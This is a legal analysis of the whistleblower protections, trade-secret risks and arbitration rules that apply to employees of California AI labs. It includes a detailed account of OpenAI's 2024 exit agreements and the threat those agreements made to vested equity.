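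The employer's defence is still powerful. SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* reports a case decided under the *Lawson* test soon after that ruling. Sacramento County defeated a dismissed analyst's claim before trial with undisputed evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim, 2025) describes a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy's case that did reach a jury. The jurors found that his report had contributed to the department's actions against him, but that the department would have taken them regardless. He received no damages, and in July 2025 the Court of Appeal held that he could not recover his lawyers' fees either.

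Under SB 497, if an employer retaliates within 90 days of the protected activity, there is a rebuttable presumption in favour of the employee's claim. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) describes the presumption as applying to section 1102.5 itself, but the bill puts it in section 98.6, a broader ban on retaliation in the Labor Code. Whistleblowers can still use the presumption, because section 98.6 covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, as *Kolla's* confirms. But an employee who wants it should bring claims under both sections, since only section 1102.5 provides for legal fees and only claims under it use the burden of proof in section 1102.6.

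### What a successful claim is worth

The best-known remedy, and the smallest, is a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation of section 1102.5, which the employer owes. The penalty previously went to the state, but SB 497 directed it to the employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this amount will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, and it is plainly right.

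Damages are a more serious threat to a lab than the penalty. The employee can sue for the losses that the retaliation caused, and section 98.6 adds reinstatement and lost wages. If a lab fired the engineer from the earlier examples halfway through a four-year equity grant worth $6 million, the engineer could claim the unvested $3 million as pay that two more years of work would have earned. That is 300 times the maximum penalty. The lab would argue that the engineer might have left anyway or that the shares might fall, and a court would have to estimate the loss. Even after a steep discount, the equity would probably be the largest item in the case.

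An employee can also complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces these laws, without hiring a lawyer. The employee must file within one year of the retaliation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The bartender in *Kolla's* filed such a complaint. The commissioner's office investigated, proposed remedies, and sued the nightclub when it declined them.

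### A dismissal after forty days

Suppose the engineer's San Francisco lab advertises that its new model refused every request for malicious software in internal tests. The engineer has seen results in which the model complied with almost a third of those requests. On 1 March the engineer emails their manager, who heads the product team, to say that the company is misleading its customers. The manager has seen the same results. On 10 April the lab fires the engineer, citing missed deadlines.

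The engineer is an employee and wrote to a person with authority over them, who is a permitted recipient. Under *Kolla's*, it doesn't matter that the manager already knew. The email cites no statute, but California's false advertising law forbids misleading statements made to sell a product. Anyone who compared the advertisement with the results would have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

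The dismissal came 40 days after the email, so the presumption in section 98.6 applies. For the section 1102.5 claim, the engineer needs evidence that the email contributed to the decision, such as a good performance review from February or a message in which the manager calls the engineer disloyal. The engineer does not have to show that the missed deadlines were invented.

The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer on 10 April anyway. January warnings about the deadlines would be good evidence, and so would the dismissals of colleagues with similar records. If the file on the engineer's performance begins on 2 March, the lab will struggle to meet that standard.

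The claim could fail if the advertisement were accurate and the engineer's email instead said that nobody should sell a model with such weak safeguards. Even if the engineer was right and the danger was greater than in the first version, it would have been hard in 2023 to name a law that the sale violated. Section 1102.5 would not have applied if the lab had fired the engineer for that email. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's statute is broader because it also protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

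Section 1102.5 also would not protect the engineer for sending the results to a newspaper, even if they exposed a crime, because it does not list journalists among those who can receive a protected disclosure. An employee who tells both an agency and a reporter keeps protection for the report to the agency, but the leak gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss them. The lab could also argue that the results were trade secrets, for which the section has its own exception.

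### Contractors and agency staff

Labs use outside workers for some of their most sensitive safety work, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but section 1102.5 protects only employees. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that an elected city treasurer was not an employee under the section, although the city paid her a salary and withheld tax from it. According to Borkenheim, the court added that the section does not cover independent contractors either. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but lower courts will probably follow it.

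Some people with "contractor" in their job title may still qualify as employees. California law treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that their work is outside its usual business, although many professional services are exempt. A tester who has worked full-time on one lab's models for two years has a reasonable argument under that rule, but a consultant with several clients and a registered company probably does not.

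Staffing agency workers are in a better position than freelancers because they are the agency's employees, and section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation by certain "client employers", businesses that use an agency's workers in their usual operations. But the definition of "client employer" comes from a statute about low-paid agency labour and excludes professional staff who are exempt from overtime. It may therefore cover agency workers who label a lab's training data but not a highly paid security researcher.

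### After the employee has left

Many lab employees speak only after they resign, and section 1102.5 protects them only in part. A new employer may not punish someone for using the section's protections in a former job. Section 98.6 extends this rule to hiring, so an applicant rejected for an earlier protected report can claim the job and the lost wages. An engineer who reported one lab to the Attorney General therefore has a claim against a second lab that rejects them for that report, if they can prove the reason.

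The section is much less clear about what the former employer may do. Suppose the engineer resigns with $3 million in vested shares, reports the lab to an agency a month later, and finds that the lab has shut them out of its next tender offer. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer from retaliating against "an employee", and the engineer is no longer one. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction also suggests that the section may not cover the engineer, since it requires an adverse *employment* action, one that materially affects the terms, conditions or privileges of employment.

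The engineer would reply that access to a tender offer is a privilege that came with the job. Former employees have some support from *Robinson v. Shell Oil Co.* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court read "employees" in federal discrimination law to include people who had already left, partly because employers could otherwise retaliate freely against anyone they had dismissed. *Kolla's* also repeats the rule that courts should read the Labor Code liberally in favour of employees. But *Brown* shows that the court will not read "employee" more broadly than it thinks legislators intended.

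I expect the engineer's case to be stronger if the report came before the resignation, because the engineer would then have been an employee when making the disclosure, even though the punishment came later. Someone who first reports after leaving has a harder case to make and may do better with a contract claim over the shares.

### Dismissal against public policy

California's courts gave some of these employees a remedy before section 1102.5 existed. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), an employee of 15 years said the oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court let him sue in tort, not only for breach of contract. An employee who wins a tort claim of this kind can recover damages for emotional distress and, in bad cases, punitive damages. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of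 Public Policy* (2025) still uses a refusal to fix prices as its example.

The facts of *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998) are closer to a safety engineer's situation. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and complained inside the company that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He later lost his job. Section 1102.5 did not protect him because it then covered only reports to the government. The court allowed his public-policy claim on the basis of federal aviation safety regulations. Employees can therefore base such a claim on a regulation that carries out a statute's purpose, as well as on the statute itself. In 2023, however, there were no rules for AI like those for aircraft parts.

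Today the claim is mainly useful because it allows larger damages, and employees often bring it alongside a section 1102.5 claim, as Cardenas did. It might also help someone who went to the press, since courts have never limited it to reports made to particular recipients, though the employee would have to persuade a judge that the leak served the relevant policy. In other ways the claim is narrower. The employee must have lost the job, must show that the protected conduct was a substantial reason for the loss, and must identify a *fundamental* policy, whereas any statute or rule is enough under section 1102.5.

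### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Federal securities law gave lab employees another route, because a false statement about safety can also defraud investors. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies that sell shares. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never went public, with raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors about its technology.

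Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Contractors and former employees can qualify, and whistleblowers who have a lawyer can remain anonymous. However, the information must concern a violation of securities law, such as deceiving investors, and a lab can build a dangerous model without deceiving its investors about it.

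SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule with a contract it never invokes. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed staff to file complaints but made them give up any whistleblower award. In a 2024 complaint, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking the same rule. Because the SEC enforces the rule, employees cannot recover damages under it, but it gives labs a good reason to write an exception for the agency into their contracts.

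Dodd-Frank also lets employees sue over retaliation and recover double back pay, but the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that only people who have reported to the SEC count as whistleblowers under the act. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. An employee who gives the company a chance to fix a problem first therefore has no claim under this provision if the company retaliates before the employee reports to the SEC. In California, section 1102.5 would still protect the internal report if it concerns a suspected violation.

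### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 fills the gap that *Digital Realty* left, but only at certain companies. It protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, other kinds of fraud listed in the Act, or violations of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It applies to companies that have registered their securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, subsidiaries whose results appear in those companies' accounts, and some contractors of public companies.

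Anthropic came within the act when it went public in November 2026. If its next annual report says that a model passed a safety test it failed, an employee who reasonably believes that this deceives shareholders can now tell a manager and have federal protection from that moment. Before the listing, the employee would have had to go to the SEC to get this kind of federal protection. The act would probably still not cover a dismissal that took place before the company registered its shares.

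The employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, compared with one year under California law. If the department has not decided the case within another 180 days, the employee can take it to a jury in federal court. The burden of proof is nearly identical to California's, as *Lawson* notes. Anthropic's audit committee must also set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns, though the law requires it only for accounting and auditing matters.

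A public listing does not help an employee who thinks the company is reckless but honest about the risks. A prospectus usually sets out the company's risks at length, and the more frankly it describes what a model might do, the harder it is to argue that the company defrauded investors about that danger.

Employees of Google and Meta have had this protection for years because Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly listed. OpenAI's employees will generally not have it until the company registers its securities, and OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so its employees' protection depends on whether SpaceX has registered securities and includes xAI's results in its accounts.

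### Why many of these claims go to an arbitrator

An employee with a good claim may never present it to a jury. OpenAI's agreement with job applicants sends such claims to an arbitrator, who applies the same law as a court, including the burden of proof in section 1102.6. But the employee gathers evidence under different rules. Unless the arbitrator allows more, each side may question three witnesses under oath before the hearing, plus the other side's experts, and may send ten written questions. In a retaliation case, the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. Three witnesses may be enough if one manager made the decision, but not if it passed through a safety lead, a lawyer, human resources and the chief executive.

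The agreement also lets the arbitrator, rather than a judge, decide most challenges to the agreement itself. Either side can still ask a court for a temporary order if waiting would make the final award useless.

California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. Section 432.6 of the Labor Code, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2019, forbids a company to make a job conditional on waiving "any right, forum, or procedure" for claims under the Labor Code. This ban would have covered section 1102.5 claims, and therefore OpenAI's requirement that applicants accept arbitration. But the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements as enforceable as other contracts and overrides state laws that discriminate against them.

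The law's drafters thought they could avoid conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act by leaving signed arbitration agreements enforceable and penalising employers for demanding them. A company could therefore have committed a crime by obtaining a contract that the courts would then uphold. Business groups sued, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) the federal appeals court for California struck the law down by two votes to one. It reasoned that punishing people for making arbitration agreements obstructs the federal act just as much as refusing to enforce them. The same three judges had upheld most of the law in 2021, but one of them later changed his mind.

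The Department of Industrial Relations says a court order now bars the Labor Commissioner from applying section 432.6 to arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. The commissioner still enforces the rest of the section, so a lab may not, for example, make applicants give up the right to complain to a state agency.

Congress can make exceptions to forced arbitration that California cannot. It made one for whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, though this does little for most OpenAI employees while the company remains private. Federal appeals courts have held that retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank can go to arbitration. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also keep its claims out of forced arbitration, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

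A state agency can also sue in open court when the employee has agreed to arbitrate, because the agency has not signed the arbitration agreement. In 2023 the California Court of Appeal let the Labor Commissioner sue Uber, although the drivers concerned had agreed to arbitrate their own disputes. The engineer fired on 10 April would have until the following April to ask the commissioner to take up the case, but could not make the commissioner sue.

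## Trade secrets, company documents and the risk of being sued

A lab may sue an employee who reports a danger for breach of the confidentiality agreement, misuse of trade secrets, or both, even if it had no right to fire the employee. Federal law gives employees a good defence if they tell an official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. The defence does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, or leaks to journalists.

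### Why a safety report contains trade secrets

California Civil Code *Section 3426.1* (2023), part of the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, defines a trade secret as information that has actual or potential economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses much the same test. Making staff sign confidentiality agreements counts as a reasonable effort, so most disputes at a lab would be about whether the information has this kind of value.

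Suppose the engineer who complained about the misleading advertisement attaches the test file to a report. The file lists the prompts that got the model to write malicious software, describes the training method meant to prevent this, and gives the failure rate. A competitor could use the prompts to test its own safeguards and could save months by learning that the training method does not work, so both are probably trade secrets. It is less clear whether the failure rate is one. The engineer could argue that the lab hides it only to avoid embarrassment, and the lab would reply that a rival could use it to win customers.

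Security weaknesses are even harder to report without disclosing secrets. An employee who wants to show that outsiders could steal a model's weights (the numbers set during training) has to explain how the theft would work.

### What the two acts punish

An employee who saw the test file as part of the job has not stolen anything, but disclosing it can still be misappropriation. Under both acts, the term includes disclosing a secret without the owner's consent while under a duty to keep it, and the confidentiality agreement creates that duty. A court can order the employee not to disclose the information, even before any disclosure. The owner can also recover its actual loss (Micheli, 2022, *California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act*). If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award, plus legal fees.

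Prison is a remote risk for a genuine whistleblower, because an unpaid report to a regulator is neither economic espionage nor theft of trade secrets under federal law. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* sets a maximum sentence of 15 years and applies only if the defendant intends to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knows that the offence will. The next section sets a maximum of 10 years for stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

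### The federal immunity, condition by condition

The 2016 act gives whistleblowers an immunity. Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to Prohibitions*, protects people from criminal and civil liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", so it also blocks claims under California's act. It covers disclosures in court papers filed under seal, and it lets employees who sue over retaliation share the secrets with their lawyers. It covers reports made outside court only if the employee meets several conditions.

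The disclosure must be in confidence. An email to an investigator would qualify, but a comment on an agency's public website would not.

The recipient must be a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, but the employee may send the information directly or through someone else. Before 2016, a narrower exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. Congress dropped that requirement, which helps lab employees who cannot tell which agency, if any, is responsible for AI. Foreign officials do not qualify, so an employee who sent unpublished results to the UK's AI Security Institute would probably have no immunity, even though the institute tests leading American models.

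The employee must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Companies can use the word "solely" to argue that an employee had mixed motives, as they did in *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), a federal case in Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for a consulting firm that served FirstEnergy, an electricity company involved in a state bribery scandal. The companies alleged that he downloaded 57 confidential files after the firm had dismissed him. His lawyer passed documents to the SEC. The companies said that evidence might yet show he had other motives, but the judge dismissed their trade-secret claims. Such motives made no difference without a wider disclosure, and the companies' own complaint showed that he had shared the files only with his lawyer and, through the lawyer, with the government.

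Most employees cannot expect to win that early, because they normally have to prove the immunity as a defence. In a Massachusetts case described in the *Pircio* opinion, cameras filmed an insurance company's employee leaving with boxes of documents on nights and weekends. He claimed the immunity, but the judge let the company's suit continue because nothing yet showed whether he had given his lawyer all or only part of the material. In a California case, the judge could not tell at the outset whether an employee had complained to a state agency in confidence. The immunity also does not cover other uses of the same secrets, such as competing with the former employer.

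The requirement of a suspected violation excludes many reports that AI safety staff would most want to make. An engineer who tells the Attorney General in confidence that the lab's advertisement is false meets this requirement. If the advertisement is accurate and the engineer instead tells the Attorney General that the model is too dangerous to sell, the engineer is not reporting a suspected violation. The lab could sue over any trade secrets in that second report, even if the Attorney General kept it private.

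Journalists are not on the list of recipients either, so the immunity does not cover leaking trade secrets to them, even if the secrets prove a crime. Leaks to the press have sometimes worked, however. Christopher Wylie revealed the harvesting of about 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising, and federal inquiries followed. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements.

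### Contracts and the notice that employers must give

The immunity applies to trade-secret law, but a lab can still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement on public-policy grounds, but an employee would rather have protection from such a suit in writing.

Many confidentiality agreements mention the whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, because the act requires employers to give notice of it in any contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. Employers can meet this requirement by referring in the contract to a separate policy on reporting suspected violations. The rule covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and it applies to contracts made or updated after 11 May 2016.

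The penalty for leaving out the notice is mild. The employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the federal act from someone who did not receive the notice, but it can still get a court order and ordinary damages. The penalty provision also does not expressly bar the similar extra damages available under California's act.

The notice can help an employee more than the penalty for omitting it would. Because Pircio's employment agreement incorporated the immunity, the judge ruled that his employer could not sue him for breach of contract over the protected disclosures. A lab that copies the statute's wording into its agreements gives its staff the same argument, though a California court would not have to follow a trial judge in Ohio.

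### The trade-secret exemption in section 1102.5

An employee who is safe from a lawsuit may still be dismissed. Subdivision (g) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) exempts from the section employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information", as well as company policies that implement that confidentiality. It makes similar exemptions for what clients tell lawyers and patients tell doctors.

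Read broadly, this lets a lab fire anyone whose report to an agency contains a trade secret. The California Public Utilities Commission took that view when it warned whistleblowers in the companies it regulates that state law does not protect private-sector employees' disclosures "that reveal a trade secret". On this reading, an engineer could safely complain that the advertisement is false but would lose protection by attaching the prompts as evidence.

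Good reasons support a narrower reading of the exemption. It applies only to employees who violate confidentiality. An engineer who sends the test file to a manager with access to the same results has not done so, so internal reports should usually stay protected. If the contract includes the federal notice, the engineer can also argue that it allows a confidential report to an official. The exemption should not help a lab that fires someone for the complaint itself and only later discovers a trade secret in the attachment.

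But none of this is settled, and the federal immunity would not resolve it, because it bars liability under trade-secret law and does not mention dismissal. A lab employee could defeat the company's trade-secret suit and still lose the retaliation claim. Employees with evidence of securities fraud at a listed company are better off, because the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such exemption.

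### Employees who copied documents

Whistleblowers may have trouble persuading anyone without documents, but copying documents is the most common reason they are sued. The leading California dispute began at BofI Federal Bank (now Axos Bank) in San Diego, where Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor, believed that the bank was hiding problems from its regulators. In early 2015 he took home about 500 pages of documents, emailed files to himself and gave evidence to the bank's main federal regulator. He also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, for safekeeping, and opened bank files on his girlfriend's computer. After he sued the bank for retaliation that year, *The New York Times* reported the case and the parent company's share price fell 30%. The bank countersued within days.

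In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant ruled that the confidentiality agreement could not stop Erhart from giving the information to the government. Taking files could be lawful if he showed that it was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. The email to his mother could be excused if a jury found that he sent it to protect relevant evidence he reasonably feared would be destroyed. None of the whistleblower laws he relied on protected leaks to the press, though he denied making any. The judge relied partly on section 1102.5 but did not discuss its trade-secret exemption, even though she thought that the bank's strategic plan, one of the files he took, was probably a trade secret. The decision is therefore weak authority on how far the exemption goes.

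The "reasonably necessary" test comes from a 2011 appeal involving Cafasso, a defence contractor's employee who copied almost eleven gigabytes of data after looking only at the file names. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but said it would not cover such "vast and indiscriminate" copying. A Virginia judge applying California law had been stricter in 2007, refusing to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents because some might prove useful. Erhart said he chose each document because it related to a specific allegation, and that he had seen every one in the course of his work. An AI researcher who downloads a whole folder of evaluation results would find it harder to claim that each file was chosen and seen in this way.

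After a 2022 trial, the jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and, according to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*, rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims. The trial court added $2.4 million for his lawyers, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*. The bank had also sued his mother and his former girlfriend. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the award and agreed that the jury could treat those suits as evidence of the bank's hostility towards him. Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (July 2025) reports that the bank then asked the US Supreme Court to undo the verdict.

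Meanwhile, the bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, had personally sued Erhart because some of the copied files contained his own tax and account records. The jury in that case found that Erhart had been whistleblowing in good faith but still awarded Garrabrants $1,502. The judge then ordered Erhart to pay $1.31 million of Garrabrants's legal fees. In *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed the whole judgment because the jury had received wrong instructions. One defined theft without requiring intent to steal. Another required Erhart to believe that the documents would otherwise be lost or destroyed, and the court found no apparent basis for that condition in California law. The court sent the case back to the trial court eight years after Erhart first spoke to the regulator.

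Garrabrants's claims did not depend on trade-secret law, so the federal immunity could not have stopped them. One claim was under section 502 of the Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing and copying computer data without permission. The immunity also does not authorise unlawful access to files. An employee who uses a colleague's password to collect evidence takes a much greater risk than one who saves a document already open on the screen.

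### Suits by AI companies against former staff

The best-known recent suits by AI companies concern employees who moved to competitors. In 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The same year, Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued a former employee and Mercor, the rival that had hired him, alleging that he took more than 100 documents about Scale's customers. Neither company alleged that its former employee had reported a danger to anyone.

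These cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat a whistleblower. A company that sues an employee for taking secrets to a competitor can argue that the competitor will profit from them. A regulator does not sell a competing model, so the lab would have trouble proving that a confidential report lost it business. Still, the same confidentiality agreement covers both situations, and an employee deciding whether to copy a file may know only that the company has sued someone for copying files.

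### The anti-SLAPP motion

California's anti-SLAPP law, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets defendants ask the court to strike out claims aimed at their speech, normally within 60 days of receiving them. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected activity, such as a statement to an official body or a public statement on an issue of public interest. The company must then produce enough evidence to show that it could win. The motion pauses most evidence gathering, and if it succeeds, the company ordinarily pays the defendant's legal fees.

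The motion can work against trade-secret claims. In *Art of Living Foundation v. Does*, a spiritual organisation sued anonymous former followers who had criticised it online. The *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2012) struck out only part of the trade-secret claim.

A lab employee sued over an essay based on public information could use an anti-SLAPP motion, since the lab would struggle to identify any secret in the essay. The motion would be much less useful to an engineer who gave a reporter the lab's actual prompts, because the lab could probably show at least a plausible claim. The California Supreme Court also noted in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that people who validly promise not to speak may lose the anti-SLAPP statute's protection when they break the promise.

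Companies can sometimes avoid the motion. It does not apply to federal claims, so a lab could sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. In 2006 the California Court of Appeal also held that the statute does not cover claims brought in arbitration, and OpenAI's agreement requires arbitration of trade secret disputes.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to guard this information. A lab may spend heavily to find out which training methods work, and a competitor that obtained the results could avoid most of that cost. Foreign states want the same information. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he took files about the company's AI computing systems while working with businesses in China. Publishing a safety report can also create danger directly, because attackers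 could use the prompts that show a safeguard is weak.

Secrecy rules may help safety staff do their work. Judge Bashant cited an older ruling that companies without legal protection for confidential information would have to limit what employees tell one another. A lab that feared leaks could restrict test results to a few executives, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem.

Those arguments are strong against a general right to publish, but much weaker against confidential reports to officials. A competitor learns nothing from a report that stays inside an agency, and an investigator can assess most safety complaints without a copy of the model's weights. Some risk remains, because hackers break into government systems and officials can leak information. The government could reduce that risk by giving employees a secure channel and letting them describe the problem before they hand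 over any files.

The need for secrecy also does not explain why the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. An engineer's report about a danger that breaks no law is no more likely to expose a training method to a competitor than a report about a false advertisement. The companies' better argument is that "danger" is vague, so staff could send an agency almost anything that worried them. The limits in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly answer that objection, since Bullock and Arnold expect that the Act would not protect reports of highly speculative harms.

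## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a release that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the practice public on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published in Vox. OpenAI gave up most of the practice within a week, so the agreements never reached a court. They still show how several terms of doubtful validity can together keep people quiet.

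### How the papers worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units issued through a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a departing employee lost every unit, vested or not, unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

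In the exit letter it sent to people who resigned, OpenAI (2024) promised to pay their remaining wages on their last day and told them to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning their vested equity. Employees who signed gave up their legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. They also promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. In return, employees received nothing beyond the equity they had already vested.

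Employees who signed also had to keep the agreement's terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people disclosed the terms. Former colleagues therefore could not safely compare agreements, and outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages, its legal fees and the employee's equity.

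The release lapsed if the employee did not sign within seven days, even though the Aestas agreement allowed 60. Vox published the documents on 22 May, along with emails in which OpenAI enforced the shorter deadline. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

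Most people gave in and signed, but one former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers and any other sale the company arranged if he did not sign. He would still own his units but might never be able to turn them into money.

The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could sell in a tender offer, how much, when and at what price. It also let OpenAI buy out any former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This worried staff because they had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when granted, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). That figure would be a poor guide to the units' value years later, and OpenAI said it had never bought anyone out at $0.

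Another term let the company cancel vested units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company", but only if it first found cause, decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or relied on one of a few technical grounds. This is somewhat narrower than Vox's description, which had the term applying to any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. The "materially adverse" ground could still cover a former employee whose criticism was putting off investors.

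### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him.

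Reports describe the amount at risk in different but compatible ways. Piper described a "huge sum" and gave no figure. Kokotajlo estimated online that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. In June 2024 *The New York Times* valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, and some later accounts round this up to $2 million. The units had no market price, so their dollar value depended on what buyers had paid in the latest private sale.

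Kokotajlo left OpenAI expecting to lose most of his wealth. Piper wrote that he had to surrender his vested equity, while OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's. The accounts differ because OpenAI withdrew the threat before it could carry it out. Anyone who left in April had 60 days to sign the exit agreement, until at least 31 May. On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

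### What Altman said and what he had signed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

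Altman signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on its last page are his. Kwon signed the exit letter that told employees to sign or lose their units. When Vox asked how the terms could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

Altman's signature makes his denial harder to accept but does not disprove it. Chief executives sign long documents they have not read closely, and he could have known about the cancellation term without knowing that staff used it to obtain promises of silence. That explanation is less plausible for Kwon, because the letter he signed stated the demand in one plain sentence. Some former employees did not believe Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had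 lied to staff about how much he knew.

The claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be true, since nobody has publicly identified a case in which it did. But the company had no need to cancel equity as long as departing employees signed the exit agreements.

### The terms under California law

No court ruled on these documents, so the analysis below applies the California rules on silencing clauses and forfeiture described earlier. The release specifies California law.

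The non-disparagement clause was probably void as written for anyone who signed after 2021. Section 12964.5 of the Government Code requires such a clause to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. OpenAI's clause made an exception for "protected rights", including the right to act together with colleagues under federal labour law, but did not mention unlawful acts. OpenAI could have argued that the general phrase was enough, though the statute calls for wording close to its own. Employees who left between 2019 and 2021 probably could not have challenged the clause on this ground, because the section did not yet cover separation agreements.

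The term that let OpenAI take back equity after a breach was probably also void as a penalty. California courts do not enforce a fixed sum that bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected from a breach. A former employee with $3 million in units could lose all of them for one derogatory remark, regardless of the harm it caused. OpenAI could also claim its actual damages, so it would have struggled to argue that the equity was an estimate of those damages.

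The secrecy clause was legally weak against non-supervisory staff, because *McLaren Macomb* protected them from such terms in severance agreements. OpenAI's clause made an exception for labour rights "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived", but few engineers would have understood this to mean that they could discuss the agreement with colleagues. The release's definition of confidential information also included "staffing" and "practices", which overlap with the working conditions that California employees have a right to disclose.

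OpenAI drafted the release of legal claims more carefully. It expressly preserved claims that employees cannot waive, including the right to recover work-related losses that Raymond Edwards had litigated. But if the units were wages, the company could not demand a release before handing them over. The form also offered only seven days and no new money, while federal law lets workers aged 40 or over waive age-discrimination claims only if they receive something they were not already owed and have at least 21 days to consider the offer.

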